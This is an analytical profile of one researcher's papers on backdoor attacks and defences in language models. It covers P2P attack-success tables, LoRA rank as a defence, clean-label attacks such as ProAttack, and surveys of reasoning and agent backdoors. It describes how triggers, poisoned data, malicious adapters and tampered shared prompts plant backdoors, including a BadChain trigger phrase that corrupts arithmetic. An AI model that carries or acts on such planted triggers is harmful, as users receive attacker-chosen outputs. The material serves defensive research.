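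The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on SST-2 with Qwen-3-8B. ModDef is an earlier defence that uses low-rank training to stop a model from fitting poisoned data too closely. CbaAttack spreads several triggers across different parts of the prompt.

| Attack | No defence | ModDef | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (rare word) | 99.78 | 31.80 | 6.03 |
| AddSent (fixed sentence) | 100 | 98.90 | 3.62 |
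| ProAttack | 100 | 99.89 | 0.33 |
| CbaAttack | 100 | 99.45 | 13.82 |

These are large reductions, and accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, however, ProAttack's ASR fell from 99.89% to only 9.54%. The defended models misclassified about 4% of clean reviews, so the 3.62% for AddSent may be only ordinary error. The 9.54% and the 13.82% probably include some errors that the attacks caused.

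In the main experiments, which used numbers as labels, P2P protected Qwen from ProAttack better than it protected LLaMA. When *P2P* repeated them with words such as "good" and "bad", the order reversed, and ProAttack's ASR was 12.17% on Qwen and 2.19% on LLaMA. Differences of about ten points evidently depend on details such as the choice of labels, so the main results don't show that P2P generally protects Qwen better.

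The results also vary by task. With P2P, every attack's success rate on AG's News was 2% or lower, but on CR, a set of customer reviews, CbaAttack still succeeded 19.73% of the time on LLaMA.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its experiments. Let α be the probability that the model answers with one of the new labels. Let ε be the probability that such an answer is the attacker's class, and β the same probability for an answer with an old label. Then:

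ASR = αε + (1 − α)β

The attack success rate (ASR) tends to zero if α tends to one and ε tends to zero, and the paper assumes that both happen after enough training. But assuming that ε tends to zero is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. Label 2 still means "negative", so a model that associates the attacker's trigger with negative reviews in general could choose 2. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

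#### What P2P adds to PDB, and what it assumes

Wei and colleagues had already used a backdoor as a defence in PDB, published in 2024, which moves the answers to new labels. According to *P2P*, this label scheme confines PDB to classification. P2P instead attaches a prefix to the correct answer, so it can also protect a model that writes text. On radiology summaries, it reduced Qwen-3's ASR from 95.6% to 0.2%. The experiments compare P2P with five other defences but not with PDB, so they provide no evidence that P2P is better than PDB at classification, where both methods work.

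Both methods depend on reserved examples, the ones that the developer relabels. The paper describes them in one place as examples that a language model has written or the developer has collected online, but in the algorithm they are a subset of the suspect dataset. Using a subset is riskier because it may contain poisoned examples. With 6,920 training reviews, 2% of them poisoned, a random fifth would include about 28 poisoned reviews. The developer would change their label from 0 to 2, which would teach the model the attacker's rule in the new labels as well. The paper acknowledges that reserved examples may carry security risks.

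A developer with enough clean reserved examples could train on those alone and discard the rest. When the researchers tested this, accuracy on AG's News fell by 8.5 points. P2P therefore makes most sense for someone with a little trusted data and a lot of doubtful data.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can easily add the harmless prompt to every query, but this is harder to guarantee if the company publishes the model. Anyone who leaves out the prompt may set off the attacker's backdoor, which is probably still there because the model trained on the poisoned examples with their old labels. None of the six attacks in the tests was designed to evade P2P.

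### Can LoRA both block a backdoor and learn one?

The P2P experiments seem to contradict the LoRA defence. They used LoRA at a low rank of 16, yet the undefended attacks succeeded almost every time. On OPT, LoRA had limited the success rates of ProAttack and BadNet to 37.84% and 15.51%, but on Qwen-3-8B the same attacks reached 100% and 99.78%.

The poisoning rate is unlikely to be the reason, because poisoning less of the data should weaken an attack. The P2P experiments used a rate of only 2% for most attacks, whereas Zhao poisoned about 14% of SST-2 in the original ProAttack tests.

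Rank could explain part of the gap if the LoRA defence needs a value well below 16. The two press accounts give no figure, and Zhao told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task. Wrong labels could explain the BadNets result, since they make an attack much easier to learn, but *P2P* doesn't specify whether its rare-word attack changed the labels. They wouldn't explain the ProAttack result, because ProAttack keeps labels correct by design.

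The remaining possible explanations are the model and the details of training. Meta released OPT in 2022, and Qwen-3 is three years newer. A more capable model may need only a small adjustment to learn a new pattern, including an attacker's. The paper lists LoRA among its settings for P2P but does not separately describe how the undefended models were trained. If they had full fine-tuning, much of the conflict would disappear. The natural reading, though, is that all the models used LoRA, and ModDef's failure against ProAttack also suggests that the conflict is real. ModDef relies on low-rank training, but ProAttack's success rate against it was still 99.89% on Qwen and 97.92% on LLaMA.

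Later work by other researchers also suggests that LoRA gives little protection against backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned data can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, the small files of trained B and A matrices that people share online. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) report that less than 1% of parameters are needed. Their backdoored adapters had ASRs of 60.4% and 70.3% before any defence, well above the LoRA results on OPT but well below those on Qwen. Someone building a poisoned adapter can choose the rank and training to suit the attack, so these studies don't show that a careful user with a low rank would be as vulnerable.

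Both sets of results can be correct, because LoRA can resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning, as Liang and colleagues found, and still fail on a particular model. But if the undefended models in the P2P tests used LoRA, rank 16 is not a safe setting for current models, even against a clean-label attack. Testing ProAttack on one recent model, at several ranks and poisoning rates, would show whether any setting is safe.

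With P2P, ASR fell and accuracy rose as the rank increased, presumably because the model also needs capacity to learn the harmless trigger. A developer therefore can't simply combine the two defences, since the other one calls for a low rank. The results above for PSIM, W2SDefense and P2P also all come from Zhao's own group, so they don't provide independent evidence for choosing between defences.

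## Collaborators, publications and public statements

Luu Anh Tuan, Zhao's postdoctoral adviser at NTU, co-authored ProAttack, ICLAttack, PSIM, W2SDefense and P2P. When NTU publicised ProAttack in August 2025, it credited a team led by Luu and didn't name Zhao, the study's first author.

Jinming Wen, one of Zhao's doctoral advisers at Jinan, co-wrote ProAttack, PSIM and ICLAttack. Wen and Weiqi Luo, Zhao's other Jinan adviser, also co-wrote a 2024 journal paper on clean-label attacks, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites. Neither is an author of W2SDefense or P2P, which fits with Zhao having left Jinan in 2024. Jie Fu, the corresponding author of the ProAttack paper, also worked on PSIM and on a survey of the field.

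Leilei Gan of Zhejiang University led the 2022 work on Triggerless, a clean-label attack. Zhao and colleagues compared ProAttack with Triggerless and claimed the best results yet for clean-label attacks. By 2024 Gan was the second author of the PSIM paper, and later co-wrote the survey. The partnership was natural, but it also meant that one of the people best placed to test ProAttack independently became a collaborator.

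Meihuizi Jia of the Beijing Institute of Technology worked on PSIM, ICLAttack, the survey and W2SDefense. Three others began working with Zhao after ProAttack and have continued to. Xiaobao Wu co-wrote the survey, W2SDefense and P2P, and Yanhao Jia co-wrote W2SDefense, P2P and DUP. Zhongliang Guo worked on the survey, P2P and the attack that uses Chinese sentence structure. Guo was at the University of St Andrews when the survey appeared and at NTU by the time of P2P. Xinyi Wu is the second author of P2P and of a later survey on reasoning. The two preprints came out in the same month, but one lists Xinyi Wu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the other at NTU.

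Zhao is the last author of all three of his papers with Man Hu's group in Beijing, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher, and a corresponding author of at least two. Luu is an author of only one. Zhao also invites students interested in model security to contact him through his homepage, so he seems to have started directing research while still a postdoc.

### The publication record

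The *Shuai Zhao* bibliography on csauthors.net has grown from 24 entries to 47. Seven works appear twice, as a preprint and as a published paper, so it lists 40 distinct works. Of the 30 that date from 2024 or later, 11 are about backdoors and four are about security for images, audio or video. Backdoors therefore make up a smaller share of his recent output than the shorter list suggested, but they are still the subject he leads on, as he is the first or last author of all 11 works.

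The table gives his published backdoor papers and three others from his time at NTU.

| Year | Work | Venue | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ProAttack | EMNLP | Main |
| 2024 | PSIM | NAACL | Findings |
| 2024 | ICLAttack | EMNLP | Main |
| 2024 | Clean-label attacks and defence | IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing | Journal |
| 2025 | Longer ProAttack study, with the LoRA defence | Expert Systems with Applications | Journal |
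| 2025 | Survey of backdoor attacks and defences | Transactions on Machine Learning Research | Journal |
| 2025 | Chinese sentence-structure attack | Information Fusion | Journal |
| 2025 | W2SDefense | ACL | Findings |
| 2025 | AntiLeakBench | ACL | Main |
| 2025 | Uni-Retrieval | ACL | Main |
| 2025 | Multimodal entity linking | NAACL | Main |
| 2026 | DUP | AAAI | Technical track |
| 2026 | P2P | ACL | Findings |
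| 2026 | Survey of reasoning backdoors | ACL | Findings |

Findings is a peer-reviewed volume that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) publishes alongside its main conference proceedings. It takes papers that reviewers consider sound but that the organisers don't select for the main programme. ACL received more than 8,300 submissions for its 2025 annual meeting, and accepted 1,700 (about 20%) for the main conference and 1,392 (about 17%) for Findings (ACL, 2025). A Findings paper therefore ranks below a main conference paper, but most submissions are not accepted for either.

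Since ICLAttack in 2024, all of Zhao's backdoor papers at ACL's conferences have appeared in Findings. The ACL Anthology pages for co-authors Man Hu and Shiqian Zhao list the two 2026 papers there.

Unlike the preprint, the ACL version of P2P presents the method as a guideline for companies that offer a model as a service and can build the harmless prompt into their system. This setting suits the method best.

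DUP appeared in March 2026 at AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference. It uses a teacher model in the opposite way to W2SDefense, which trains a poisoned model to behave more like a clean teacher. Hu and colleagues first detect suspicious inputs by looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal layers, then train the student to disagree with its teacher on those inputs, changing only a small set of parameters. The method needs no outside clean model, so the teacher is presumably the poisoned model itself.

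### Work outside security

The three non-security papers in the table all have first authors who regularly work with Zhao. Xiaobao Wu led AntiLeakBench, which addresses the problem that a language model may score highly on a test from memory if the answers were in its training data. Newly collected questions don't fully solve this, because a new web page can repeat old facts. Wu, Zhao and their co-authors instead build questions fully automatically from facts that changed after the model's training data ends.

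Yanhao Jia led Uni-Retrieval, a search system for science and engineering teaching. A teacher may want to search with a sketch or a description, but most systems are designed for ordinary text or photographs. The team built a dataset of more than 24,000 query pairs in different styles. Their model stores what it learns about each style in a "prompt bank", which it can update while in use.

The third paper, led by Cong-Duy Nguyen, is about multimodal entity linking, the task of matching a name in an illustrated text to the correct database entry. A model learns this partly from wrong answers, and it learns little from those that are too easy to rule out. If the right answer is a basketball player, another basketball player is a more useful wrong answer than a river. The researchers choose wrong answers by Jaccard distance, which for two sets of attributes A and B is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.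 A small distance means two entries share most of their attributes, so the model has to find what distinguishes them.

### The survey of backdoor attacks

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by how much of a model the attacker has to train. The survey has ten authors at five institutions, and its opinions belong to all of them. According to Zhao's homepage, the journal gave it a Survey Certification, a label for surveys that reviewers consider especially thorough or insightful.

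The authors use three categories:

- **Full-parameter fine-tuning.** The attacker retrains the whole model. In BadGPT, for example, the attacker poisons the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. The language model then picks up the backdoor from those scores.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.** The attacker trains only a small set of parameters. One method is to train a malicious LoRA adapter, merge it with a useful one, such as a coding assistant, and share the result.
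- **No fine-tuning.** The attacker works only through the model's input. An example from BadChain asks how many of his 21 candies Tom gave away if he has 10 left. The trigger phrase "in arcane parlance" makes the model multiply the correct answer, 11, by 2.1.

The paper sorts attacks this way because retraining a whole model gets more expensive as models grow, which gives attackers more reason to use the other two routes. The categories help show who could carry out an attack, but several methods fit them badly. The paper lists BadEdit under full-parameter fine-tuning, although BadEdit edits only a few of the model's parameters. It lists PoisonedRAG there too, although the attacker only adds false texts to a database that the model consults. It also discusses PSIM among defences that modify a model, although PSIM only blocks poisoned inputs.

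Zhao and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the field, including some in Zhao's own work. They write that defences can easily detect the explicit triggers in attacks such as ICLAttack. They also argue that clean-label attacks work only where there are few possible labels. Tasks such as translation or mathematical reasoning have no ready-made set of examples that already have the attacker's answer.

Researchers also lack an efficient way to tell whether a model contains a backdoor. PSIM assumes that it does. Applying such a defence to every model wastes computing power and may make models without backdoors less accurate. The authors recommend a test for backdoors that needs little computing power. This would be more useful to most users than another defence, since it would show whether they needed one.

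They also call for defences that work against many kinds of attack, closer checks on instructions and worked examples, and research into why backdoors form. The conflicting results for ICLAttack strengthen the case for their proposed common benchmark, which would have standard datasets, models, poisoning rates and measures. ELBA-Bench and BackdoorLLM partly provide this, but studies still calculate attack success in different ways.

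The most debatable recommendation is that researchers should work more on attacks that need no fine-tuning. Zhao and his co-authors argue that this would reveal more about how backdoors work and help people deploy models safely. It would also reduce the resources attacks require. Zhao's later papers have mostly followed the other advice, with W2SDefense, DUP and P2P all aiming at broader defences.

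The survey also covers helpful uses of backdoors. A dataset's owner can plant a few marked examples in it and later check whether someone else's model reacts to the mark, which would be evidence that the model was trained on the data. Other researchers have used a secret prompt as a trigger for safe answers. P2P, which came later, uses a similar idea.

### Backdoors in reasoning

Zhao is the corresponding author of a second survey, *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which covers backdoor attacks on models that work through a problem in steps. It groups attacks by what happens to those steps. In an associative attack, the trigger makes the model skip its reasoning and go straight to the attacker's answer. In a passive attack, the model reasons but follows a rule the attacker planted. In an active attack, the model learns a faulty pattern from poisoned examples and applies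 it to new problems. ICLAttack and BadChain belong to the active group.

Hu and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to active attacks. Independent tests of BadChain fit this claim, but those of ICLAttack do not, so it does not hold for all active attacks.

They also judge existing defences, including W2SDefense and DUP, insufficient against attacks on reasoning. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, they warn that checking the final output isn't enough. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a GPT-based agent, a setting that Zhao's main experiments don't cover. Triggers persisted in 78% of attacks on the agent's memory, 60% of attacks on its tools and 44% of attacks on its planning.

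### What Zhao has said in public

Zhao's 2026 comments to Help Net Security are the only interview with him found in searches. The article describes him as a research fellow at NTU, which is consistent with a postdoctoral position.

Zhao's main warning was about shared prompts. People often copy published templates because a prompt's wording affects how well a model performs. He said an attacker who tampered with prompts in open datasets or other shared resources could introduce a backdoor without causing "noticeable anomalies".

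This is a plausible route, but copying a ProAttack prompt into a clean model does not trigger a backdoor by itself. The user would also have to train on the tampered data, or copy poisoned examples along with the template, as in ICLAttack.

Zhao said his group's LoRA defence works, but that "its role as a general-purpose defense remains limited in practice", because users have to tune it carefully for each task. Tuning is harder than that suggests, because a user can easily measure how each rank affects accuracy, but can't measure how well it blocks a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Users who tune the model in the usual way would therefore choose the rank with the best accuracy, and could let the backdoor in.

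The papers' ethics statements are joint, so they aren't evidence of Zhao's personal views. The first survey accepts that attackers might misuse its list of open problems, but argues that the research community needs the information. Hu and colleagues describe their survey as purely defensive in intent, which fits less well with their suggestions for future work, including triggers that are harder to notice and attacks that transfer from one model to many. *P2P* acknowledges that somebody could turn its harmless backdoor into a new attack. None of the three statements mentions withholding details or warning developers before publication.

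Searches found no talk by Zhao, and no statement from him on long-term AI risk, alignment or regulation. He did co-write a 2024 technical survey of direct preference optimisation. Developers use this method to align models with human preferences by training them on pairs of better and worse answers.
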